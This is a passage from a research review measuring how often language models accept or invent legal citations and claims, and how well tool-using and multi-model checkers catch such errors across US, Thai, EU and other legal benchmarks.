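The six small models that took the full test accepted invented things 16.2% of the time when asked whether they exist, and 33.4% of the time when asked what they mean. Stronger models showed a larger difference on a subset of 1,060 terms, most of them medical or scientific. Gemini 3.6 Flash accepted 6.3% when asked about existence and 41.6% when asked about meaning. GPT-OSS-20B, on its lowest reasoning setting, accepted 4.1% and 54.8%, respectively.

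The legal part of the benchmark has 725 invented terms, such as "contempt bonis" and "reversion nullius". The six small models accepted them at these rates:

| Model | Asked whether the term exists | Asked what it means |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.8% | 14.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 10.9% | 16.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 12.0% | 37.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.1% | 34.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.8% | 55.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 37.8% | 87.7% |

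The averages are 20.6% and 41.0%, somewhat worse than on the benchmark as a whole. Models also vary widely. Gemma 3 explained nearly nine in ten nonexistent legal terms, about six times the rate of Qwen 2.5.

Legal training did not help the one specialized legal model in the test. SaulLM 7B, a version of Mistral 7B trained further on legal text, accepted 89.7% of the invented legal terms across the four basic types of question, compared with 63.8% for the original Mistral model. In a similar comparison in medicine, one specialized model did better than its general counterpart and another did worse. Larger models were not reliably better either. On the subset of 1,060 terms, Llama 3.3 70B explained the meaning of 50.9%, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B explained 26.4%.

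A model may also accept few fabrications because it is cautious in general. Jung and Gonen found that the models that did best on invented things, including the two Qwen models, also tended to abstain more often on common, real ones. Abstentions can also contain new errors. Of 64 abstentions that they checked by hand, 11 contained false or invented information about something related. A model could correctly say that an article doesn't exist and then refer the user to another that is also wrong.

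These rates for legal terms don't carry over to article numbers, because a model can guess at the meaning of "contempt bonis" from its parts but can't guess what "Article 34" covers from its number. The effect of the question's form seems more likely to carry over. Alrajeh's results are consistent with this, since the models accepted 19.2% of the false pairings in direct yes-or-no questions but named an article in about 30% of their responses to traps. The comparison is only suggestive because the two sets of questions were different.

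### When the right authority is missing

The widest evidence on newer models comes from US court decisions. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) uses passages in which a court cites an earlier case and summarizes its holding (what that case decided). The model is given the passage with the summary removed and must choose the right holding from a list. In 1,670 of 5,314 items, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, so the right answer was "none of these". The passage shows how the court used the citation, but the models can't read the cited case.

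Demir compared six ordinary language models with four decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. In the table, choosing "none" counts as a flag. Recall is the share of items with a missing holding that a model flagged, and the false-alarm rate is the share of all other items that it flagged.

| Model | Type | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | Decision | 69.9% | 26.2% |
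| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Language | 62.2% | 4.2% |
| d1-ultra | Decision | 59.0% | 9.5% |
| pplx-decider v1.2 | Decision | 43.5% | 1.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | Decision | 39.2% | 9.5% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | Language | 38.4% | 7.0% |
| Mistral Small 2603 | Language | 34.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Language | 32.9% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Language | 18.9% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Language | 14.4% | 2.1% |

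Recall ranged from 14.4% to 69.9%, and newer models did not always score well. Claude Haiku 5.5 did only slightly better than GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024. Jev had the highest recall, but partly because it chose "none" so often. About 55% of its "none" answers were correct, compared with about 87% of Gemini's, so Gemini's result looks better for most users.

These results don't describe the strongest models, because Demir mostly tested cheap ones and ran the language models on their lowest reasoning settings. The test also depends less on memory than Alrajeh's does. When Demir removed the case names and citations from the passages, accuracy on the original task fell by only 0.5 to 5.7 points, so the models got most of what they needed from the passage. The test covers only one way for authority to be missing, which is a holding swapped for a similar one. A case might also have been overruled,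 come from the wrong jurisdiction, or not exist.

Requiring two models to agree caught more errors than using one. On the items that Demir set aside for this comparison, Gemini chose a wrong holding 18.4% of the time. When Demir accepted its answer only if pplx-decider chose the same option, the rate fell to 9.4%, at about 1% extra cost. But the share of items sent to a person even though the correct holding was on the list rose from 3.0% with Gemini alone to 12.7%. Unlike the majority voting that failed on Colombian law, this method doesn't have to pick an answer when the models disagree, because it sends the question to a person. It can't catch an error that both models make.

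## How well do models judge a claim when the text is supplied?

Tests that supply the legal text in the prompt are a good way to study reading separately from memory, because not knowing the law can't by itself explain a miss. The most detailed one uses US court decisions, and the tests that use regulations are smaller or measure something slightly different.

### Contradictions and absences

Demir and Canbaz's benchmark, PARCEL, contains 3,396 claims about New York court decisions. A model wrote the claims, and the researchers showed it 180 explanations from real appeal briefs so that the claims would sound like a lawyer's work. They then gave seven models the full text of a decision and one claim to label as supported, refuted or not found, with a short instruction and no worked examples.

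| Model | Accuracy | Refuted claims accepted | Not-found claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 97% | 3.4% | 3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 95% | 2.4% | 8.3% |
| GLM-4.7 | 94% | 1.2% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3 235B | 93% | 3.0% | 12.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 9.1% | 11.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 90% | 6.7% | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81% | 4.4% | 48.8% |

Accuracy scores understate the differences between the models. Llama's accuracy was 16 points below Gemini 3's, but it accepted about 13 times as many claims that the decision doesn't address. It also accepted fewer refuted claims than GPT-OSS did, so a test with only refuted claims would have ranked it in the middle of the group.

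On average, the models accepted 4.3% of refuted claims and 15.4% of not-found claims. Llama accounts for about half of that gap. The other six models accepted 9.9% of not-found claims on average, still more than twice their rate for refuted claims. The gap almost disappears for Gemini 3, but that model also helped write the claims, so its result is weak evidence that better models have solved the problem.

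The results also depend on how Demir and Canbaz made each claim false:

| Change to the claim | Correct label | Average accuracy | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A condition altered, such as "if" to "regardless of" | Refuted | 97% | 93–100% |
| The outcome reversed | Refuted | 96% | 91–99% |
| A name swapped for another in the same decision | Refuted | 91% | 80–98% |
| The majority's view credited to a dissent, or the reverse | Refuted | 86% | 77–98% |
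| A plausible detail added | Not found | 81% | 45–97% |
| An argument added that the court never discussed | Not found | 80% | 66–93% |
| A precedent added that the decision never cites | Not found | 72% | 24–95% |

The last row covers what Demir and Canbaz call phantom citations, which they describe as the hardest kind. Average accuracy was lowest on these, mostly because Llama got only 24% right. The other six models averaged about 83% on phantom citations and 84% on undiscussed arguments. Phantom citations are the easiest kind to catch without a language model, because a text search for the precedent's name would find nothing in the decision.

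Absence is probably harder to judge because a reader has to go through the whole decision to show that the court never discussed an argument, while one sentence is enough to refute a claim that the court reversed a conviction. *AbsenceBench* (2025) suggests a more technical cause. Models in that test often failed to identify what had been removed from a document, even when they also had the original. One possible explanation is that attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs each part of its input when producing the next word, works on text that is present and so can't act on a gap. Models found the gaps more easily when a marker showed where text was missing.

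That explanation fits PARCEL only in part. A model can search the text for a phantom citation by name, but it has no specific name to look for when a line has been deleted. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, separates the two problems. When AI judges proposed errors in the notes, a checking panel upheld 32.2% of the wrong doses, 24.6% of the fabrications and only 6.1% of the omissions. Invented details were thus closer to contradictions than to omissions in how easily they could be confirmed. The legal counterpart of an omission is a claim that leaves out an exception, such as "a company must report a breach within 72 hours". PARCEL tests altered conditions but has no category for dropped ones, so its 97% may not apply to them.

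### When outside knowledge replaces the text

Demir and Canbaz read the 27 claims that at least six models got wrong. They found that some contained very small changes, and that models repeatedly relied on general legal knowledge instead of the decision. In their example, the claim is that the defendant was appealing a conviction for "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The decision upholds a conviction under section 600(2)(a) of New York's Vehicle and Traffic Law but never describes the offense. The claim is correct, because that section covers leaving the scene of an accident that injures someone. Most models labeled it supported, but the benchmark's answer is "not found".

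Many lawyers would accept the models' answer here. The decision names the section, the section defines the offense, and the claim follows from the two together. Taranukhin and Shwartz's label "inferential support" might fit better than "not found". Demir and Canbaz report no human check of the labels across the dataset, so some of the 27 may reflect debatable labels rather than model errors. They also don't say how many of the 27 involve outside knowledge.

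The habit is still risky because it works only when the model's memory is right. A model that remembers the proposed 96-hour breach deadline as current law could approve a memo that uses it.

A more direct way to test whether a model uses the supplied text is to change the text and see whether the answer changes. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues did this in *Verdict Without the Rule* (2026), using compliance questions from 20 areas, including data protection, finance and online platform policies. They gave each of five models a rule and a description of a case, and asked whether the conduct complied. They then deleted the rule, swapped it for one from another area, or changed "must" to "must not".

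The verdicts rarely changed. Deleting the rule changed 5.3% of them, reversing its obligations changed 7.0%, and swapping it changed 8.2%. The four general-purpose models were right 90% to 92% of the time with the real rule, and their accuracy without any rule was within four percentage points of that. The case description alone was usually enough to get the answer, so a company that saw about 90% accuracy when testing such a system might wrongly conclude that the system applies its rules.

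Easy cases explain much of this. For each general-purpose model, Sadhu and colleagues selected the 94 to 187 cases, out of roughly 3,900, in which deleting the rule turned a right answer into a wrong one. Swapping the rule changed the verdict in 73% to 100% of those cases. This shows that the models can respond to a rule, but the check is somewhat circular because it selects cases in which they had already done so. The standard prompt also cut each rule off at 300 characters, so it may have omitted the important clause in some cases. All five models are also small or old by late-2026 standards.

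When the researchers supplied the full rule and told the models to quote the relevant clause before deciding, no model improved significantly, and one lost 2.8 points on the cases where verdicts had been least sensitive to the rule. A correct quotation before a verdict is therefore weak evidence that the verdict depends on the quoted clause.

### Would several models do better than one?

Only eight of PARCEL's claims (0.24%) were misjudged by all seven models. Demir and Canbaz infer that combining models, for example by majority vote, could substantially reduce the risk of accepting a false claim. Their counts can be used to test this inference.

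| Models that got the claim wrong | Claims |
|---|---|
| At least 3 | 290 |
| At least 4 | 158 |
| At least 5 | 75 |
| At least 6 | 27 |
| All 7 | 8 |

A majority vote fails when four or more models are wrong, except in a few cases where the wrong answers split between two labels. It would therefore be right on about 95% of the claims, compared with 91% for the average model and 97% for Gemini 3 alone.

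The vote does poorly because the models tend to be wrong about the same claims. Given each model's accuracy on each label, four or more would be wrong together on about 25 claims if their errors were independent, but this happened on 158. Some of the excess may come from wrong labels, since every model that judges a mislabeled claim correctly is counted as wrong.

*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a formula for this effect. If each of N models is right with probability p, and the average correlation between any two models' results is ρ, then the share of models that are right on a given question has this variance:

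variance = (p(1 − p) / N) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With no correlation, the variance shrinks toward zero as N grows, so a large enough vote is almost always right if p is above one half. With positive correlation, the variance never falls below p(1 − p)ρ, however many models vote. N correlated models give the same variance as N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured an average correlation of 0.46 among 15 models on a mix of general benchmarks. At that correlation, seven models are equivalent to fewer than two independent ones.

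Chen also explains that a system that picks one of several models' answers can't be right when all of them are wrong, so the share of questions that every model gets wrong limits its accuracy. For PARCEL, where every model was wrong on only eight claims, the limit is 99.8%, but reaching it would require knowing which model to trust on each claim. On Chen's mix of benchmarks, the best single model scored 92.3%, and a perfect choice among the 15 would have scored 96.7%. The best of four automatic methods for choosing gained about 9% of that difference, and even that may have been chance. Similarly, Manrique and colleagues found that at least one of their 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions in the Colombian benchmark, but the majority vote scored below the best model.

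Choosing more varied models helps a little. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models share more errors when they come from the same developer and when they are individually accurate, so the most accurate models are not the most independent. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), groups of models selected for diversity gave fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups on all ten benchmarks, with a maximum reduction of 4.3 per 100 questions.

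Instead of taking a vote, a checker could accept a claim only if every model calls it supported and send the rest to a person, as in Demir's test of two models. With all seven models, the checker would accept at most eight of PARCEL's roughly 2,550 false claims (0.3%), compared with 3.5% for Gemini 3 alone. It would also send between about 11% and 15% of the supported claims to a person, mostly because of Llama. Without Llama, it would accept at most 27 false claims (1.1%) and send at most about 5% of the supported ones to a person.

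So Demir and Canbaz are right that combining models could help, but the evidence favors requiring agreement over taking a vote. However, these bounds come from claims that one model generated, and a firm would have to pay to run six models on every source.

### Tests that supply regulations

*Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (Pall, 2026) introduces IndiaFinBench, a set of 406 questions about documents from India's securities regulator and its central bank. In 62 of them, the task is to determine whether two supplied passages from different documents contradict each other. This is useful to test because newer circulars in this field often replace older ones.

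Twelve models scored between 79.0% and 98.4% on these questions, with an average of 91.5%. That average is only about six points above the 85.5% that a program would score by always answering "no", because "no" is the right answer to 53 of the 62 questions. Two models, Mistral-7B and Gemma 3 4B, scored below 85.5%.

Those two models and seven others nevertheless caught every real contradiction, and the remaining three missed one each. Nearly all the errors were false alarms, including 13 by Gemma. In one, Llama 3.3 70B flagged "five per cent" and "5%" as a conflict. The detection results agree with PARCEL's finding that models are good at spotting contradictions, but nine contradictions are too few to measure how good. A model that catches only three in four would still have about a one-in-13 chance of catching all nine. The questions also don't test whether models recognise that a passage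 doesn't address the point, because such passages count as "no contradiction".

The human comparison also rests on limited data. One volunteer with no background in finance or law got 14 of 17 contradiction questions right, and 80.0% of 60 questions overall. IndiaFinBench's web page, *Can language models read India's financial law?*, gives a "human expert" score of 69.0% on 100 questions and reports that all 12 models beat it. Pall's paper doesn't include that figure and finds no statistically reliable difference between the volunteer and any of the models.

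Two tests in drug regulation do measure absence. *RegDivergence-101* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) has a model compare one requirement from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with one from the European Medicines Agency and decide whether they agree, they diverge, or one agency is silent on the point. Claude Haiku 4.5 had an F1 of 0.91 on agreement, 0.81 on divergence and 0.78 on silence. These scores fall in the same order as PARCEL's, but only 21 of the 101 pairs involve silence. The 95% interval for the silence score runs from 0.61 to 0.91, so its gap from the divergence score could easily be due to chance.

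The results from *FDARxBench* look like the opposite of PARCEL's. Given the full text of a drug label and a question the label couldn't answer, the leading commercial models declined to answer about 99% of the time. However, they also declined many questions that the label did answer. Scores that count both kinds of error ranged only from 0.70 to 0.80, and the smallest model, with eight billion parameters, scored highest. The difference from PARCEL may come from the form of the task, because a model can accept a false claim just by agreeing with it, but has to find an answer itself when asked about missing information.

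Finance provides the least favorable result. *K-FinHallu* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used documents from South Korea's financial regulator and its consumer agency to create customer conversations of up to eight turns, and planted errors in half of the answers tested. Given the conversation and ten retrieved passages, Llama 3.3 70B was right 72.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On PARCEL, the same model's balanced accuracy is about 85% if "refuted" and "not found" both count as flags. The Korean test differs in language, length and kinds of error, so the gap doesn't show that financial rules are harder to check than court decisions. It does suggest that a score on single, well-formed claims overstates how well a checker would do on a customer chat.

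These scores show little about progress over time. Trautmann, Ostapuk and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Groundedness of Legal Question-Answering Systems*, tested checkers on answers drawn from cases, statutes and regulations, and the best reached a macro F1 of 0.8. PARCEL's best model reached 0.97, but on different texts with different planted errors.

### From one decision to a body of rules

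Skill at spotting contradictions seems likely to carry over from court decisions to regulations. An altered condition looks much the same in both, and models did well on altered conditions in PARCEL and on contradictions in IndiaFinBench. Regulations have no exact equivalent of confusing a majority opinion with a dissent, though the closest in EU law may be citing a recital, which explains a law's purpose, as if it were a binding article.

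Judgments about absence are less likely to carry over, because a regulation, unlike a decision, is often not one complete document. Article 33 of the GDPR requires companies to report data breaches to the authority "competent in accordance with Article 55". A model that receives only Article 33 can't confirm a claim about which authority that is, even if the claim is true. Labeling the claim "not found" would be correct for that article but misleading about the law. Wu and colleagues faced this problem when they labeled an agency as silent. They had to search all of its guidance, and they still treat those labels as uncertain.

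Outside knowledge can also help in a way that PARCEL can't reward. A company might give its checker a June 2026 copy of the EU's AI Act and a memo stating that the duties for high-risk systems begin in August 2026. The supplied text supports the memo, but the date has since changed. A model that followed PARCEL's instructions perfectly would approve the memo, while one that also used knowledge of the amendment might flag the date. A checker for regulations should therefore report separately whether the supplied text supports the claim and whether that text appears to be out of date.

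## What changes when a model can look the rule up?

With a search tool, a model can find a provision, open it and compare it with the claim, so it no longer depends on memory or on text the user supplied. The best evidence on how much this helps comes from a test on US court briefs and another on Thai statutes. In both, most models with tools caught or avoided nearly all citations to nonexistent authorities. They had more trouble with real authorities cited for the wrong point, and some models concluded that a genuine source was fake because a search failed.

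### The checking procedure

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson tested models inside an agent, a program in which the model picks an action, reads the result and picks again, here up to 30 times per excerpt. Its main source was CourtListener, the Free Law Project's free database of US court opinions. The instructions set out roughly this sequence:

1. List every citation in the excerpt, with any quotation and legal point attached to it, and mark each one as pending.
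2. Look up the citation's volume and page. If that fails, search the database by case name, and then search the web.
3. Compare the case name in the database with the name in the brief.
4. Open the opinion, search it for the quoted words, and note which page they are on.
5. Read enough of the opinion to judge whether it supports the legal point.
6. Mark each item as correct or fabricated, or leave it pending.

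The model rewrites its list after every action. The researchers chose this design because another agent they tried lost track of its verdicts in long runs.

Most of these steps also apply to regulations. If a memo cites Article 34 of the GDPR for the 72-hour deadline, step 2 succeeds and the error appears only in step 5. A checker for regulations must also choose the version that was in force on the relevant date, a step this list lacks.

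### Results with and without tools

The researchers ran five models on 390 of the 1,300 excerpts in their benchmark, LePhantomCite, first without tools and then with the agent. They also ran Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, with the model Opus 4.8 and access to the web and CourtListener.

| Model | Recall without tools | Recall with tools | Precision without tools | Precision with tools | F1 without tools | F1 with tools |
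|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 58.2% | 84.4% | 36.9% | 40.8% | 45.2% | 55.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.5% | 66.9% | 25.3% | 16.9% | 32.0% | 27.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 31.5% | 65.0% | 45.9% | 28.9% | 37.4% | 40.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 30.7% | 55.1% | 14.9% | 21.1% | 20.0% | 30.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 35.1% | 41.1% | 14.6% | 12.0% | 20.7% | 18.6% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | – | 62.8% | – | 76.1% | – | 68.8% |

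With tools, recall rose for all five models, but precision fell for three. Gemini caught many more errors, but only about one in six of its flags was correct, so its F1 score fell. Qwen3-8B's F1 score also fell.

GPT-5 caught more of the errors, but Claude Code had by far the best precision and therefore the best F1 score. The researchers did not run Opus 4.8 without tools or inside their own agent, so it is unclear how much of Claude Code's lead comes from the model and how much from the program around it.

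These precision figures are also higher than a law firm should expect, because real drafts probably contain a smaller share of false citations than LePhantomCite does. If that share were 6.57%, as in GPT-5.1's drafts, and recall and false-alarm rates stayed the same, GPT-5's precision would fall to about 13% and Claude Code's to about 41%.

The scoring slightly favors GPT-5. The researchers reviewed GPT-5's false alarms, found that some were typos by the original lawyers, and added those typos to the answer key. They don't report doing the same for the other models, so a real mistake that only Claude Code noticed may still be scored as a false alarm.

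### The errors that tools miss

Recall varied much more between types of error than the overall figures suggest.

| Planted error | GPT-5 | Claude Code | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3.6-27B | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent case | 100% | 93.5% | 100% | 100% | 83.9% | 58.1% |
| Mismatched name | 100% | 83.8% | 100% | 96.5% | 84.2% | 49.1% |
| Misquotation | 95.2% | 71.7% | 78.6% | 64.3% | 42.9% | 31.0% |
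| Misrepresentation | 83.2% | 66.4% | 60.3% | 48.9% | 51.1% | 45.8% |
| Wrong page | 52.8% | 3.6% | 18.9% | 50.9% | 26.4% | 18.9% |

According to the paper's conclusion, misrepresentation was the hardest type for every system. In these figures, however, wrong page numbers were harder for all of them except Qwen3.6-27B, where the two types are only two points apart.

Claude Code's 3.6% is probably about right, although it looks like a misprint because the paper gives it a margin of error of 14 points. Claude Code's results on the other four types account for nearly all of its overall recall. Across those four types, it caught about 74% of the errors and GPT-5 caught about 91%.

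Liu, Stammbach and Henderson blame the poor page results on missing data. Official page numbers often appear only in Westlaw and Lexis, two subscription databases, and 19.9% of the opinions that the agents retrieved had no page markers or no usable text. The model was sensibly instructed not to report a page error in such cases, but the scoring still counts the error as missed. Missing data probably doesn't explain all the misses, because GPT-5 missed 47% of the page errors, more than twice the share of opinions with this problem.

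Wrong page numbers matter less for regulations. The closest equivalent is a wrong paragraph number within the right article, and the official text includes those numbers. The misrepresentation row is more relevant, and even GPT-5 missed about one in six of those errors.

### When a genuine source is missing from the database

Much of the weaker models' low precision comes from gaps in CourtListener. The test contains 132 genuine citations that a CourtListener lookup can't find, many of them because they use Westlaw or Lexis numbers. Gemini flagged 65.9% of these as fabricated, Qwen3.6-27B 62.1%, Qwen3-8B 46.2%, GPT-OSS 40.9%, GPT-5 25.0% and Claude Code 10.9%.

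Judging from the published recall rates, this test contains only about 31 planted citations to nonexistent cases. A checker that treated every failed lookup as proof of fabrication would therefore be wrong about four times in five, even though the test has an unusually high share of fabrications.

GPT-5 did better by checking other sources, confirming 40 of the 132 citations that way and leaving 33 unresolved. One brief cited *Walters v. Benedict College* by its Westlaw number, which CourtListener did not recognize. GPT-5 searched the web, found a federal court document that cited the case by the same number, and accepted the citation. A matching citation is reasonable evidence, but it will get weaker as fabricated citations accumulate in court records, because a fake that several people have copied could pass the same check.

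Claude Code often searched for the opinion itself when the lookup failed. This avoids false alarms, but it leaves the citation number unchecked. In a real 2025 filing, a lawyer cited *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* by a Westlaw number that belongs to a different case. A checker that found *Tinch* by name could miss the wrong number.

The same problem arises with web addresses. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) counted a cited address as invented if the page did not load and the Wayback Machine, a large archive of old web pages, had no copy. By that measure, 3% to 13% of the addresses that ten models and research agents cited were invented. The archive is incomplete, so some of these may have been real pages that it never saved. When the researchers opened 600 addresses that their automated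 check could not classify, 89% were working pages or pages that block automated visitors.

How often a failed search suggests fabrication depends partly on the country. In Canada, the nonprofit CanLII publishes judgments from all courts for free, and its coverage is nearly complete from 2001 on, so a 2015 case that isn't there is suspect. Regulations are usually easier to check than cases, because governments publish the main text of a law. Gaps are more likely in lower-level material such as regulators' circulars and implementing rules.

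### Running out of steps

GPT-5 missed about 49 planted errors. In about 18 of those cases, it used up its 30 steps before it finished checking the citation. In about 15 others, it failed in more basic ways, such as ending early or returning its answer in the wrong format.

GPT-5 reached the limit on 29.5% of the excerpts, so a higher limit would probably help, but the model also wasted many of its steps. It repeated an identical citation lookup in 39.7% of the excerpts, usually after a search had failed. In 8.2% of them, a search succeeded, but GPT-5 then searched the same opinion again in slightly different words. When the second search failed, it sometimes began to treat a citation it had already confirmed as doubtful.

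Long documents will make this worse. GPT-5 averaged 15.3 steps per excerpt, or four or five per citation. The longest brief the researchers collected has more than 1,000 citations, so checking it at that rate would take over 4,000 steps.

### Thai statutes: searching and inventing

*NitiBench+* is the largest test on legislation. As of November 13, 2026, it had compared 33 models on 500 cases from three Thai courts, in areas including tax, finance, labor and administrative law. Each model answered from memory, then with a tool that searches the statutes in force on the date of the decision, and then with the sections the court relied on. The models had to decide the cases and cite their sources, and software looked up every section they cited, so the test doesn't measure whether models can detect fabrications themselves.

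The software counts a citation as invented if its collection doesn't contain the law, or contains the law but no section with that number. The collection covers 106,041 sections of 5,912 laws. It doesn't include every ministerial regulation or royal decree, so the software excludes citations that can't be checked against it. This avoids the false alarms that Gemini raised in LePhantomCite, but the software would probably also miss an invented ministerial regulation.

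| Model | Invented sections, from memory | Invented sections, with the search tool | Searches per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 8.6 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 14.9% | 1.1% | 10.3 |
| SEA-LION v4.8 30B | 24.4% | 0.1% | 4.7 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 37.6% | 0.7% | 5.3 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 44.3% | 0.5% | 2.9 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 53.0% | 6.7% | 2.9 |
| OpenThaiGPT 8B | 23.8% | 23.8% | 0.0 |

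The best models hardly needed the lookup tool to avoid inventing sections. Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections from memory and invented none. The tool helped weaker models much more, when they used it. OpenThaiGPT never used it, and its rate of invented sections stayed the same.

The benchmark's developers conclude that the rate depends only on whether the model searches, which is mostly right. All 13 commercial models used the search tool, and all had rates of about zero with it. But Nemotron 3 Nano and its Omni version searched equally often, and Omni still invented sections 13 times as frequently. Rao and colleagues found a clearer example of a model failing to use a tool's results. They gave models a program for checking web addresses, and GPT-5.1's share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6%. The much smaller gpt-5-nano ran the same checks but kept proposing addresses that the program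 had already rejected, sometimes for as many as 14 rounds of correction.

Training a model on legal text doesn't necessarily help it search. OpenThai 2.0 Legal is a version of Nemotron 3 Nano Omni with further training on Thai law. It made no searches, and 19.4% of the sections it cited were invented, compared with 6.7% for the original. But GLM 5.3 FlashX Legal, another legal version of a general model, searched more than its original.

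A fabrication rate of zero also means less when a model has search results, because the models copied section identifiers from the text they retrieved, so their citations were almost certain to exist. The citations could still be irrelevant. With the search tool, Claude Fable 5.1 found 88% of the sections the court had relied on, but only 39% of the sections it cited were among them. Many of the extra citations were probably to related law and did little harm, but checking whether a section exists can't distinguish those from mistakes.

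### What a lookup of article numbers catches

The software that produced these rates runs the simplest check available for legislation, since it needs only a list of laws and their section numbers. It costs little to run and gives the same answer every time. Of the 19,815 invented citations it found across the 33 models, 82% named a law that doesn't exist and the rest cited a nonexistent section of a real law.

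The same check would have caught none of the fabrications in Alrajeh's study of Saudi law, where the questions named the law and the models cited real but wrong articles.

A lookup is more useful if it also returns the article's title and text, since the title can show that the cited article is about a different subject. When the citation is to the right article but the claim overstates what it says, a person or a model still has to read the text to catch the error, which raises the same difficulties as the tests that supplied the source.

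A number lookup can also raise false alarms. Legislatures insert new articles between old ones, so a checker with an outdated list will flag a genuine new provision as invented.

### The right section in the wrong version

Sometimes a search finds the correct section and still leads to the wrong answer. In one *NitiBench+* case, a woman died with no spouse, children, living parents or named beneficiary, and her sister claimed her old-age payment from Thailand's social security fund. The Supreme Court rejected the claim in 2014 because the section did not then list siblings among those entitled to the money. A 2015 amendment added them. A model that reads today's text will wrongly answer that the sister can claim, while citing the right section number and quoting the text accurately.

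Such changes are common. Of 156,650 decisions by four Thai courts or groups of courts, 50.7% cite at least one provision that the legislature has since amended or repealed. The figure for the Supreme Court is 67.1%.

To measure how the version of the law affects answers, the benchmark's developers gave 13 open models the correct sections for 1,670 cases, once as worded at the time of the decision and once as currently worded. Three other models graded the answers from 0 to 10, using the marking rules of the Thai bar exam.

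| What happened to the law after the decision | Average points lost by reading the current version |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.01 |
| Amended, wording only | 0.00 |
| Amended, with a change to the relevant rule | 0.45 |
| Repealed, so no current text exists | 0.79 |

These losses were moderate, given that the models averaged only about 3.5 points with the right version. Better models lost more, probably because they base their answers more closely on the text they get. Muse Glimmer 30B, the strongest of the 13, lost 1.35 points when the law had been repealed.

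Checking section numbers would hardly reveal whether a model used the right version of a rule. Where an amendment had changed the rule, the score for citing the correct sections fell by only 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The final verdicts also changed little, and most of the loss came from weaker reasoning. None of the 53 legal benchmarks that the developers reviewed grades whether a model used the right version.

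Searching old versions of the law recovered part of the loss. Compared with searching only current law, it raised scores by an average of 0.11 points where the law had been amended and 0.47 points where it had been repealed. The gains were limited because even the historical search found the court's sections only 48% of the time, and because some models rarely searched.

In this test, the software picked the date and showed the models only the matching versions. The developers recommend that real systems do the same instead of relying on the model to choose. Somebody still has to supply the right date, which isn't always obvious. A court may apply the law that was in force when the events took place rather than the law in force when it gives its decision. Similarly, in compliance work, if the EU extends its deadline for reporting data breaches to 96 hours, a question about an earlier breach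 could still depend on the 72-hour rule.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

In finance, a checker may have to redo a calculation as well as find a source. *FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) describes a system that checks answers about companies' financial filings. The system retrieves passages and tables, splits the answer into individual claims, and labels each one supported, contradicted or unverifiable. For a figure such as a profit margin, it picks one of 47 formulas, takes the inputs from the tables and recalculates the result, allowing a difference of 0.5% for rounding.

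The system's small checking model had a precision of 92.7% and a recall of 90.2% on a set of 1,200 answers. These scores are much better than those on LePhantomCite, but the tasks are too different to compare directly. References to regulations are one of the six types of claim the system checks, and it checks them against evidence from company filings. The results therefore don't show how well it would find the right article of a banking law.

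When the system finds no evidence for a claim, it searches again and then rewrites the claim with a source. Guo and colleagues don't treat such claims as supported, since a lack of evidence against a claim doesn't confirm it. However, their hallucination rate counts both unverifiable and contradicted claims, so a true claim would raise the rate if the search failed to find its source, much as a gap in CourtListener raised Gemini's false alarms.

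In a four-week trial, 24 financial analysts asked the system 1,847 questions and reported 27 errors that it had missed. Just over half of these involved calculations for which it had not retrieved the necessary numbers. The true number may be higher, because the analysts could report only errors they noticed.

The system's recall also dropped to 71.4% when a wrong figure was within 5% of the correct one. Such near misses are a concern for regulations too, as the off-by-one article numbers in Alrajeh's study show.

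## Why can a model answer correctly and still miss a fabrication?

A model needs to recall only one provision to answer a question about a law from memory, but rejecting an invented provision requires evidence that nothing in the law matches it, which usually takes much more knowledge. Suppose a law has 99 articles, each on a different subject, and a model has reliably learned 60 of them. The gaps in its knowledge don't affect its answers about those 60 subjects. If questions are spread evenly across the articles, it could answer about 61% of them without guessing.

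Now suppose the user asks which article caps fines for charities, and no article does. None of the 60 articles matches, but the cap could be in one of the other 39. A model that treated every unmatched question as a trap would catch all the traps, and its false-alarm rate would be u, the share of articles it hasn't learned. If b is the share of questions that are traps, the earlier formula for precision becomes:

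precision = b / (b + (1 − b) × u)

| Articles learned | If half of all questions are traps | If one in ten is a trap |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 72% | 22% |
| 90 | 92% | 55% |
| 98 | 99% | 92% |

If the model had learned 60 of the articles and one question in ten cited a fabricated one, 78% of its flags would be wrong. If it were missing only one article, 8% would be wrong.

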